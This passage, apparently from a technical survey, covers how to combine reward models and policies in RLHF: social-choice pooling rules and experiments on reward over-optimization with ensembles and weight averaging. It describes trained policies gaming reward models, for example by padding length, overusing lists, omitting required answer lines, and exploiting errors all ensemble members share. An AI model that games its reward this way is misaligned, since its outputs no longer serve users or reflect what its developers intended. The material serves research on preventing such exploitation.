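If the members represent people with different values, their disagreement is no longer error, and there is no gold reward to establish who is right. The rule for merging them determines whose wishes count and by how much. Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, has results on most of these rules, and many of those results depend on whether one person's scores can be compared with another's.

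### Whose scale counts

Averaging rewards assumes that everyone scores on the same scale. In the earlier example, one person scores responses A, B and C at 2, 0 and 1, and another scores them at 0, 2 and 1, so the mean reward ranks all three equally. If the first person's scores are multiplied by ten while both people's preferences stay the same, training on the mean with $\beta = 1$ produces a policy that gives A about 99% of the time.

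Simpkins and Isbell showed the effect in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a small game where a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf. A separate module learned each task, and the program chose the action with the highest total value. When they multiplied the wolf module's reward by ten, the rabbit's final score fell.

The scale set by preference data measures how consistently a group chooses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a group that picks the same response 98% of the time gives it a lead of about four points, while a group that picks it 88% of the time gives it a lead of about two. Members of the first group may simply agree more with each other, without caring more.

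Multiplying policies has the same problem, but it is harder to see because it depends on how peaked each policy is. As the earlier example with doubled scores showed, the more peaked policy pulls the product further towards the response it makes most likely. People who can influence their own reward model therefore have a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

Some training recipes, including GRPO and DPO, remove this incentive by discarding the intensity of preferences. Suppose the first person is nearly indifferent, with scores of 0.2, 0 and 0.1, while the second still gives 0, 2 and 1. Under the mean reward, B has a probability of 0.49 and A has 0.20. After GRPO's normalization, the two people count equally and the responses tie. Because the normalization is per prompt, someone who cares about medical advice but hardly cares about poetry gets the same influence over both.

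### How each rule settles a conflict

A mixture of policies is a lottery in which each person's policy is drawn with a probability equal to that person's weight, so a sharper policy brings no extra influence. Nobody gains by submitting a policy other than the one they want, because their submission has no effect when someone else's is drawn. But a lottery involves no search for a compromise, and people whose policies aren't drawn may get a response they strongly dislike.

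The product of people's policies favours responses that everyone finds acceptable, and it gives each person something close to a veto. If one person's policy gives a response a probability of 0.5 and another's gives it 0.000001, their equally weighted geometric mean is about 0.0007 before rescaling. The veto weakens as the group grows. If 99 people's policies give the response a probability of 0.5 and one person's gives it 0.000001, the geometric mean is 0.44.

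If one person's policy gives a response a probability of one in a million, taking the minimum of the policies keeps it that low, however many people want the response. This veto protects minorities, but it can end in deadlock when no response is acceptable to everyone. The essay *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that must agree unanimously to change a pizza's topping. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. A system that declines to answer when its policies don't overlap similarly favours the default, which gives power to whoever chooses that default.

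The worst-case reward scores each response by the satisfaction of the person who likes it least. Maximizing it differs from maximizing the worst-off person's average satisfaction across responses. Suppose both people score C at 0.9 instead of 1. A coin toss between A and B gives each person an average of 1, so it beats C by the second standard if we ignore the KL penalty. C still has the higher worst-case reward, because either result of the coin toss leaves one person with 0. Which standard is better depends on whether fairness across many conversations can make up for unfairness in a single one.

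### What the pooling theorems rule out

Statisticians call the mixture linear pooling and the product geometric pooling, and have studied both as ways to combine experts' probabilities. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews this literature, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out the main theorems. Each theorem identifies which pooling rules have a given property.

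| Property | Mixture | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all members agree, the result is their shared opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An event's pooled probability depends only on the members' probabilities for that event | Yes | No | No |
| Updating on shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same result | No | Yes | No |
| Any two events that every member considers independent stay independent | No | No | No |

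In the early 1980s, János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pooling has the first two properties. Because of the second property, nobody can manipulate the pooled probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events.

The product lacks this protection. Suppose that in the three-response example, A is "Yes", B is "Yeah" and C is "No". Each policy gives "No" a probability of 0.24, but the product gives it 0.33 because the two policies favor different wordings of the same answer. The minimum gives it 0.58. A developer who merges policies over exact strings may therefore mistake a difference in style for a conflict of values.

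The third property, external Bayesianity, is an argument for the product. Multiplying every policy by the same factor $L(y)$ multiplies their weighted geometric mean by $L(y)^{\sum_i w_i}$, which is $L(y)$ because the weights sum to one. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) describes all the rules with this property and gives conditions under which they reduce to the geometric mean.

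For policies, the evidence could be a filter or an extra reward that everyone accepts. Suppose a safety filter removes B. Filtering the two policies and then mixing them gives A a probability of 0.50, while mixing them first gives it 0.61. The product gives 0.50 in either order. For mixtures, the order changes the result at every weight strictly between 0 and 1. Since only mixtures have the first two properties, a rule can have all of the first three only if it gives one person all the weight.

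Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling suits a group that wants a fair procedure, and geometric pooling suits a group trying to find the truth from shared information. If the members have separate private information, they recommend multiplying the probabilities without first raising them to exponents that sum to one. If the members also share a prior, dividing it out gives the earlier formula for the sum of two rewards.

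Their distinction roughly matches the one between conflict and error, and it somewhat supports using a mixture when values conflict. But the theorems are about beliefs, and a group can report a 50% chance of rain without harming anyone. A policy that gives each of two incompatible responses half the time will disappoint someone every time.

### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids comparing different people's reward scales by replacing scores with rankings. Ordinary voting rules need a list of candidates, and there are far too many possible policies to list. The paper instead describes a policy by its state-action occupancy, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. The possible occupancies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a person's average reward is a linear function on it.

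A policy's rank for a person is then the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies the person likes no better than that one. With one prompt and three responses, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". If a person scores A, B and C as 2, 0 and 1, a policy that gives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time has a rank of 87.5%. Multiplying that person's scores by ten or adding a constant to them doesn't change the rank.

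Several voting rules carry over:

- The proportional veto core lets a group containing 60% of the people block a policy if they all prefer slightly more than 40% of the volume to it. To find an unblocked policy, each person in turn removes the policies they like least, up to about $1/n$ of the total volume for $n$ people.
- Quantile fairness looks for the policy whose lowest rank for any person is as high as possible.
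- Approval voting counts the people for whom a policy ranks above some threshold $\alpha$. Plurality voting is the case $\alpha = 1$, which counts only those who get their best possible policy.
- The Borda count adds up the ranks.

Alamdari and colleagues proved that, however many people there are, there is always a policy that every person ranks above at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of the polytope's volume. The polytope's centre of mass is one, because any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex solid leaves at least that share on each side. No higher guarantee is possible in general. If many people each want a different response, at least one of them gets their favourite no more than an equal share of the time.

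Some rules are much harder to compute than others. Given a way to estimate volumes, the veto core and quantile fairness can be computed in polynomial time. Approval voting also takes polynomial time for thresholds up to $1/e$ but is NP-hard above 7/8, and plurality is hard even to approximate. The complexity of the Borda count is unknown, but a policy that everyone ranks above a fraction $q$ of policies achieves at least $q$ of the highest possible Borda score. The researchers solved the harder cases with integer programming.

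One test of the rules used a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. The simulation had 243 states and six actions. Each person cared about different warehouses, and the penalties were on randomly chosen scales. With five people who each cared about one warehouse, the Gini index of inequality was 0.44 for maximizing total reward, 0.29 for maximizing the minimum reward, and 0.02 for both the Borda count and quantile fairness. Maximizing total reward led the inspector to almost ignore one person.

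The comparison favours the ranking rules because the researchers drew the scales at random and removed them before measuring inequality. If the larger penalties had meant that some people had more at stake, ignoring the difference would have been a mistake.

Each rule took less than ten minutes, after up to two hours of sampling random policies. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions, and a language model has a state for every possible piece of text. Volume is also a poor measure for language models because nearly all possible policies write nonsense, so any fluent policy would rank near the top for everyone. Ranking policies against samples from the reference policy would help, but the result would then depend on what that policy tends to write.

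### Why an arbiter needs values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied how to build one agent from several sub-agents with their own rewards. Each sub-agent sends a central arbiter its Q-value for every possible action, which is the total reward it expects if the agent takes that action now. The arbiter chooses the action with the highest sum of Q-values.

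If the sub-agents sent only their preferred actions, the arbiter could miss a good compromise. Suppose two sub-agents value actions A, B and C at (2, 0, 1.2) and (0, 2, 1.2). One recommends A and the other B, even though C has the highest total value, at 2.4 compared with 2 for each of the others. Shi and colleagues rely on the same loss of information to prove that no method can recover a compromise from policies trained without a suitable penalty. A policy trained with the usual KL penalty keeps more of this information, because its probabilities show how far each response falls short of the best.

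The sub-agents must also predict the future correctly. In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, each one assumes that it will choose every later action itself. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can either wait or go to one of two goals, each worth 1 point to a different sub-agent. Reaching a goal ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, each sub-agent values waiting at 0.9, because it expects to reach its own goal next. The values for waiting add up to 1.8, compared with 1 for either goal, so the agent waits forever.

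The error comes from adding the sub-agents' separate maximums where the agent can achieve only the maximum of the sum:

$$\sum_i \max_a Q_i(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Randomness doesn't fix the problem, because waiting looks strictly better. Russell and Zimdars showed that the combined agent becomes optimal if the sub-agents learn with Sarsa, an algorithm that updates each Q-value using the action the agent actually takes next. In the example, the sub-agents would learn that waiting leads to only one of the goals and is worth at most 0.9 in total, so the agent would stop waiting.

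Combining separately trained policies one token at a time leads to a milder version of this mistake. Each policy's logits reflect how it would continue the text alone, which is why the combined model in the two-token example started with "a" too often. Training one model on the mean reward avoids the problem because that model learns from responses produced under the combined objective.

### Where the two approaches conflict

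Q-decomposition adds values across sub-agents, so it has to compare their scales, which *Policy Aggregation* is designed to avoid. Simpkins and Isbell describe a 2006 result, based on Arrow's impossibility theorem, that limits what any method avoiding this comparison can achieve. With three or more actions, no arbiter can meet all of these conditions: it handles any set of sub-agents, follows unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant alternatives, is unaffected by rescaling a sub-agent's values, and never lets one sub-agent always win. Q-decomposition fails the rescaling condition, and the Borda count over volumes fails the one on irrelevant alternatives because a policy's rank depends on every other policy in the polytope.

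Simpkins and Isbell used a benevolent dictator, an arbiter that has its own reward, written by the programmer, and learns which module to follow in each state. With this arbiter, multiplying the wolf module's reward by ten no longer affected the rabbit's score. But the arbiter follows one module at a time, so it can't choose a compromise that no module recommends, and the programmer now has to judge how much each goal matters when writing the arbiter's reward.

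A person's ranking of all randomized policies shows how strongly they prefer one response to another. For example, someone who prefers C to a coin toss between their best and worst responses must value C at more than halfway from the worst to the best. *Policy Aggregation* keeps this information and leaves out only how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's. When the preferences being combined are parts of one developer's goal, such as food and safety for the rabbit, the developer can decide how much each part counts, and Q-decomposition is the better model. Adding values across separate people requires some independent evidence of what each has at stake.

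### One reward model for different groups

In ordinary RLHF, developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train one reward model, rather than average rewards from different groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences. The model learns the average probability of preferring each response, weighted by each group's share of the data. With two groups, its error for one group is the other group's share times the difference between the two groups' probabilities. They also prove a lower bound on how much reward a group loses, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share shrinks.

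Suppose 80% of the data come from people who prefer response 1 to response 2 nine times out of ten, and 20% from people with the opposite preference. In the pooled data, response 1 is preferred with probability 0.74, which corresponds to a reward lead of about one point. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, training with $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 74 to 26 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, response 1 becomes about 35,000 times as likely as response 2, and the minority's preference has almost no effect.

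The proposed remedy sorts annotators into groups and trains a reward model for each. The algorithm repeatedly assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrains the models. It then looks for

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

by finding the group with the lowest average reward at each step and training the policy on that group's reward. This protects the worst-off group on average, not on every response.

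In a test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive and short ones. Chakraborty and colleagues then used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The accuracy figures below come from one pair of opposed groups, and the win rates against the starting model are averages over three pairs.

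| Training | Reward model accuracy, group A | Reward model accuracy, group B | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 55% | 53% |
| One reward model, groups 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 56% | 48% |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| One reward model per group, max-min | – | – | 57% | 57% |

With 50 test prompts per pair, these averages have a standard error of roughly four points. The loss to group B at 10:1 is fairly clear, but the advantage over balanced data is not. The researchers also didn't compare their method with the mean of the two groups' reward models, so the experiment supports learning separate rewards more than it supports the max-min rule.

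The main reply is that a single reward can be enough if it gives each group the right weight. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) rewrites the max-min objective as training on one weighted sum of the groups' rewards, using the weights that make the best achievable result lowest. The impossibility result therefore applies to a reward learned from pooled comparisons, where population shares set the weights, but not to all single rewards. Because averaging rewards is equivalent to multiplying their optimal policies, the same policy is also a weighted product of the groups' optimal policies. A developer with one policy per group could search for this policy by adjusting the weights in the product.

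The same paper also incorrectly claims that the worst-case weights always fall on one group. In the three-response example, the weights are one half each, and the max-min policy gives every response a probability of one third. Training on either person's reward alone would leave the other with an average score of 0.42 instead of 1.

The max-min rule also depends on comparable scores. Adding 3 to the second person's scores makes the rule maximize only the first person's scores, as happened with the closely related worst-case reward in the warehouse experiment. Measuring each group's gain over the reference policy removes the arbitrary constant but not the difference in scale.

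Some conflicts don't need a single answer, because users with different tastes can choose different models. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, build a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every weighting of $d$ goals. They prove that it needs at most $d\,\big(2 + \tfrac{6}{\mu}\log\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big)^{d-1}$ policies, where $\mu$ and $\alpha$ set the permitted error. At $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is about 360 policies for two goals and 24 million for four. Their algorithm skips weightings that its existing policies already cover and needs far fewer in practice. A portfolio can't settle a conflict between a user and someone else whom the response affects, such as the target of a harassing message.

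## Experiments on over-optimization with reward ensembles

When several reward models estimate the same target, an experimenter who knows the target can check which merging rule works best. Nearly all such experiments merge reward estimates rather than policies. Their results for the mean reward are still relevant to the product of policies, because training on the mean reward would produce that same product if training were exact.

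### Five reward models that differ in seed

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of over-optimization with reward ensembles for language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and their gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and in the noisy runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. The reward models matched held-out labels 60 to 75% of the time. The researchers combined the scores of five reward models by taking the mean, the worst case, or the mean minus half the variance, and compared each rule with the average result of using a single reward model.

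The first experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. For $n = 12{,}500$, the KL divergence from the original policy, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is about 8.4. Selecting responses by the ensemble's worst-case reward or with a variance penalty showed no over-optimization, with or without label noise. Selecting them by the mean reward avoided over-optimization only when the labels were clean.

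At the largest $n$, the ensembles' gold reward was higher than a single reward model's by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. (The paper's abstract gives the overall figure as up to 70%.) These percentages depend on the gold score's zero point, which is arbitrary for a score learned from comparisons, so the shape of the curves is stronger evidence than the size of the gain.

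Over-optimization was harder to eliminate with reinforcement learning. After 3,000 steps of PPO with no KL penalty, the worst-case reward and the variance penalty had reduced it but not removed it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest without a noticeable loss of gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, 0.2, and its policy ended up with a clearly lower gold reward. The ensemble mean did best with a KL penalty of 0.1 in the noisy runs.

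Disagreement among the ensemble's members helps explain the difference between the rules. When the policy trained on the mean of reward models trained on noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times, which suggests that the policy was finding responses that only some members overrated. With a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance grew by only about 20%. This is weak evidence by itself, because the penalty directly trains the policy to reduce variance, but the gold reward was also higher than with the mean alone.

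Other settings mattered less. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member added little. Most values of $\lambda$ worked about equally well. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, and across different amounts of training data.

Two features of the design favour ensembles. First, the researchers flipped labels at random, so the noise did not consistently favour any kind of response. Human annotators often make consistent mistakes, such as rewarding confident or lengthy answers, and every ensemble member would learn that bias. Second, in their main comparison, the researchers chose the KL penalty for each method using the final gold reward, which a developer can't see.

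### Five reward models with different pretraining

Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network start with the same internal features, so they may make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much this matters. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each run used a different random seed, which determined the network's initial parameters and the sample of text it saw. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for each size and task. From these they could build five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, or only in fine-tuning.

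The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The first two used human preferences and had no gold model, so the researchers evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data. For the largest reward models, they also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data.

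The 25 reward models had similar accuracies on held-out data, typically varying by about one percentage point or less. They differed much more when choosing the best of 64 summaries. Pairs of 3-billion-parameter reward models chose the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run, and 26% if they did not.

Reward ensembles detect more error when their members come from different pretraining runs. The best of 64 summaries, as chosen by one reward model, scored 2.21 points above an average summary on that model. The gain was 1.96 points on reward models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 points on those from other runs. Models from the same run therefore revealed an overestimate of 0.25 points, less than half of the 0.53 points revealed by models from other runs. Even the larger figure is only a lower limit on the error, because all the models were trained on the same preferences.

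The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the larger T5 model preferred the selected response to one from the starting policy. All the reward models had 3 billion parameters. A single reward model scored 85.3% on Reddit summaries and 77.9% on assistant replies.

| Merging rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds | Summaries, pretraining seeds | Replies, fine-tuning seeds | Replies, pretraining seeds |
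|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Worst case | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Every ensemble beat the single reward model, and the mean came first in all four columns. This seems to contradict Coste and colleagues, who found the cautious rules safer. The size and quality of the reward models may explain much of the difference. With the smallest T5 reward models and varied pretraining, subtracting a standard deviation beat the mean on summaries, 73.1% to 72.1%. Coste and colleagues obtained their main results with reward models of only 44 million parameters, and in their experiments the mean failed only when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The cautious rules seem to do more good than harm when individual members are unreliable. With better members, averaging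 already removes much of the random error, and a further penalty also discards good responses.

Reinforcement learning again exposed more over-optimization than best-of-$n$ sampling. The next table shows the average score that the larger T5 model gave to assistant replies from policies trained against the smallest reward models. The KL penalty weakens from left to right.

| Reward used in training | KL penalty 0.1 | KL penalty 0.05 | KL penalty 0.025 |
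|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

With the weakest penalty, every policy scored lower than it had at 0.05. Using ensemble members from different pretraining runs limited the drop far more than subtracting the standard deviation did. Subtracting it helped slightly when the members shared a pretraining run but made the result worse when they did not. With the largest reward models, the score kept rising for the varied ensembles even at a penalty of 0.01, while it had begun to fall for a single reward model.

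On the factual news summaries, both kinds of ensemble gave only small gains. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models had learned the same shortcut of favouring short summaries.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in the trained policies' outputs. They used the 770-million-parameter reward models and the mean of an ensemble with varied pretraining.

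- About 8% of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists, among both preferred and rejected replies. After training, roughly half of the policy's replies were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage that they copied from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences.
- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

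For the news summaries, policies trained on each member alone changed in the same way as the policy trained on the ensemble. The lists, however, became more common only in the policies trained on three of the five members, so the other two may have given them lower rewards. The researchers didn't test whether the worst-case reward would have prevented the lists.

A seed changes only what the training data leave open, so members can share a bias towards length and differ slightly in its strength. Suppose five members add 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points for each extra sentence, although extra sentences have no real value. The worst-case reward still adds 0.90 points per sentence, so it encourages length almost as strongly as the mean. The variance after $m$ extra sentences is $0.005m^2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the lower confidence bound is therefore

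$$m - 0.0025\,m^2$$

This keeps rising until the summary is 200 sentences too long.

Eisenstein and colleagues give a related explanation of why ensemble disagreement can fail as a warning on responses unlike the training data. Earlier work found that ensemble members disagree most near the boundary between classes, which here means responses that are hard to classify as good or bad. Far from that boundary, the members can all confidently extrapolate the same trend. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses with clearly high scores, and so away from the region where disagreement is a useful warning.

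Penalizing disagreement can also make the remaining errors harder to notice. The penalty lowers the score of responses that only some ensemble members overrate, which increases the policy's incentive to produce responses that all of them overrate. By the end of training, low disagreement may mean that the reward is accurate or that the policy is exploiting an error that all the members share.

### Cheaper ensembles

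Besides averaging the parameters of several reward models into one, there are other ways to avoid running many full models. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network and takes the lowest score. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this achieved about the same gold reward as three separate models. But the members share nearly all their features, and Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on summarization in which disagreement between such layers was only weakly related to error. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the members more varied by giving each its own low-rank adapter. In reinforcement learning, this worked better than separate scoring layers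 alone, though the shared network first needed full training on preference data. Using the mean of the members' scores worked about as well as using a lower confidence bound. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) reduces training time by freezing the base layers of ten reward models, so all ten share any fault in those layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses no ensemble and estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model. If $e$ is the vector that this layer receives for a response and $M$ summarizes the same vectors for the training data, the uncertainty is proportional to $\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$, which is large for unfamiliar vectors. The estimate assumes that the vectors represent responses well, so it can miss a bad response that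 the network represents as an ordinary good one.

### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

A reward model can also carry a warning about unfamiliar responses without needing a second reward model to disagree with it. In April 2026, *From Curiosity to Caution* tested a penalty of this kind in best-of-$n$ sampling:

1. Take the internal features that the reward model computes for a response, $T(x,y)$.
2. Train a second network, $P(x,y)$, to predict those features on ordinary responses from the policy.
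3. Score each new response by its reward minus a multiple of the prediction error, $\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$.

The second network predicts well on responses like those it was trained on and badly on others. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used such errors as a bonus to make agents explore, but here the error counts against a response.

The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the true reward was whether the final answer was correct. The researchers trained the second network only on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. They tested it on other GSM8K problems, harder problems from MATH-500, and varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the best accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

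| How the response was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward entirely worked best. The features also mattered, since accuracy on GSM8K at $n = 512$ never exceeded 74.9% when the second network predicted the output of a random network instead. Making the second network more accurate didn't help, because it then also predicted the features of unusual responses too well.

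Some of the improvement came from formatting. The prompt required the final answer on a specially marked line, but the reward model often gave higher scores to long explanations that omitted this line. In one example, a wrong answer without the line ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model and fell to 996th with the penalty. According to the paper, most responses to easy problems contain the right answer, but not all follow the format. A simple format check might have achieved part of the gain.

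The experiment didn't include an ensemble, so it can't show that the penalty works better than one. The experiment is relevant because the penalty doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models. If five reward models all overrated a strange response, the penalty could still flag it. But it would also penalize an unusually good response and miss a fault that ordinary responses share. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy isn't trained against the penalty. If it were, it might learn to write bad responses whose features are easy to predict.

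### Caution in an earlier stage of training

Two months later, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) that caution can make over-optimization worse. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed set of preferences, with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a larger $\beta$ is more cautious. They then trained each version further with reinforcement learning on the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K.

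The researchers measured damage by adding up the gap between the reward estimate and the true reward over training, with each divided by its value at the start of the run. They counted negative gaps as zero. The total rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, as did average disagreement among the reward models, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. They concluded that a policy trained too cautiously at first becomes easier to exploit later.

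Three results are too few to support this trend. They would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, yet the paper reports the trend as statistically significant. The gap was also negative for most of the training, which by the paper's definition means true performance had grown more than the estimate, relative to the start.

For the smallest $\beta$, the gap fell to about −3 million, most likely because the starting accuracy was zero. The formula would then divide later accuracy by roughly $10^{-7}$, and an accuracy of 36% would give almost exactly that figure. If so, the measure would have shown no damage whenever that run got any answers right, making the least cautious policy look safest.

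The measured variety of responses was almost the same in all three versions, which doesn't support the paper's explanation that a larger $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied and so leaves it open to exploitation. The paper's derivation also gives the opposite result, that variety increases with $\beta$, as the formula for the optimal policy implies when the reference policy is uniform. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages because the researchers strengthened the penalty in the later stage along with $\beta$.

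Even if this result were sound, it would not be evidence against cautious ensembles, because the reinforcement learning used the mean reward and never penalized disagreement. The experiment varied how cautious the starting policy was, not how cautiously the rewards were combined. However, the reward models disagreed more about the policies whose responses were closer to the average of their training data. This is weak evidence that disagreement and unfamiliarity are separate signals, and a developer might need both.

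### What a gold reward can show

Experiments with a gold reward are a good way to compare merging rules because they give every rule the same target and show when training should have stopped. Fairly consistently, ensembles have beaten single reward models, and cautious rules have helped most when the reward models in the ensemble are noisy. It is harder to predict from these experiments how a rule would perform with real users.

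Gao and colleagues warned that reward models tend to resemble one another, and that warning applies to these experiments too. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced their larger T5 judge with PaLM 2, they saw more over-optimization in the same policies. They found the lists and the overlong summaries by examining the text itself, since an average score would not have shown either.

Checking answers against known solutions doesn't require a gold model, but it works only for questions that have known solutions. As the formatting problem shows, the scores can also depend on how well a model follows instructions, as well as on whether its answers are correct.

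The policies in these experiments were small by current standards, from under 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. A more capable policy may exploit reward errors that a weaker one would miss, as happened in 2022 work that Coste and colleagues cite. An ensemble that prevents over-optimization for 3,000 training steps with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy could therefore still fail with a larger policy or a longer run.

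Coste and colleagues also kept their reward models fixed throughout training. Some developers instead collect new human comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, which could correct an error that every ensemble member shares. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much in that setting.

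## Experiments on over-optimization with averaged weights

A reward ensemble has to run every member on every response. Averaging the members' parameters instead gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member. Researchers have averaged the parameters of reward models, trained policies and reference policies, but only averaging reward models combines several estimates of the reward.

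### Why averaging parameters can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks can easily produce a bad one. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch can therefore learn the same function with their units arranged differently, and averaging them mixes unrelated units. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained network largely avoids this, because the copies start with the same arrangement and stay close to it. Their parameters tend to stay in one connected region of low loss, a property called linear mode connectivity. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) define two reward models as having this property if, at every point on the straight line between their parameters, accuracy is at least the weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

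For small changes, a first-order approximation shows what the averaged network computes. Let $z(\theta)$ be the logits that a policy gives to the possible next tokens, and let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting point. Then

$$z(\theta) \approx z(\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0) \cdot \nabla z(\theta_0)$$

The weights sum to one, so averaging the parameters averages the logits:

$$z\Big(\sum_i w_i \theta_i\Big) \approx z(\theta_0) + \sum_i w_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_0) \cdot \nabla z(\theta_0) \approx \sum_i w_i\, z(\theta_i)$$

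Averaging the logits of several policies gives their token-by-token product, which approximates the policy trained on the mean reward. A reward model outputs a score instead of logits, and by the same argument, averaging the parameters of several reward models gives a model that approximates their mean reward.

The next term in the expansion shows when this breaks down. Let $\bar\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of one logit. Then

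$$z(\bar\theta) \approx \sum_i w_i\, z(\theta_i) - \frac{1}{2} \sum_i w_i\, (\theta_i - \bar\theta)^\top H\, (\theta_i - \bar\theta)$$

The error grows with the square of the distances between members. In the earlier one-parameter example, the logit of the unsafe response is $-\theta^2$. The members at 3 and −3 both have a logit of −9, but the averaged network has a logit of 0, and the second-order term accounts for the whole difference. Long training runs and very different settings or data can push members too far apart.

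Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues popularized the method in *Model soups* (2022), mainly for image classifiers. Developers usually fine-tune a model several times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out data and discard the rest. Averaging the parameters of several versions often gave a better model than the best single one. The simplest recipe averages all the versions equally, while a greedy recipe adds a version only if doing so improves the average's held-out accuracy.

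### Averaging reward models

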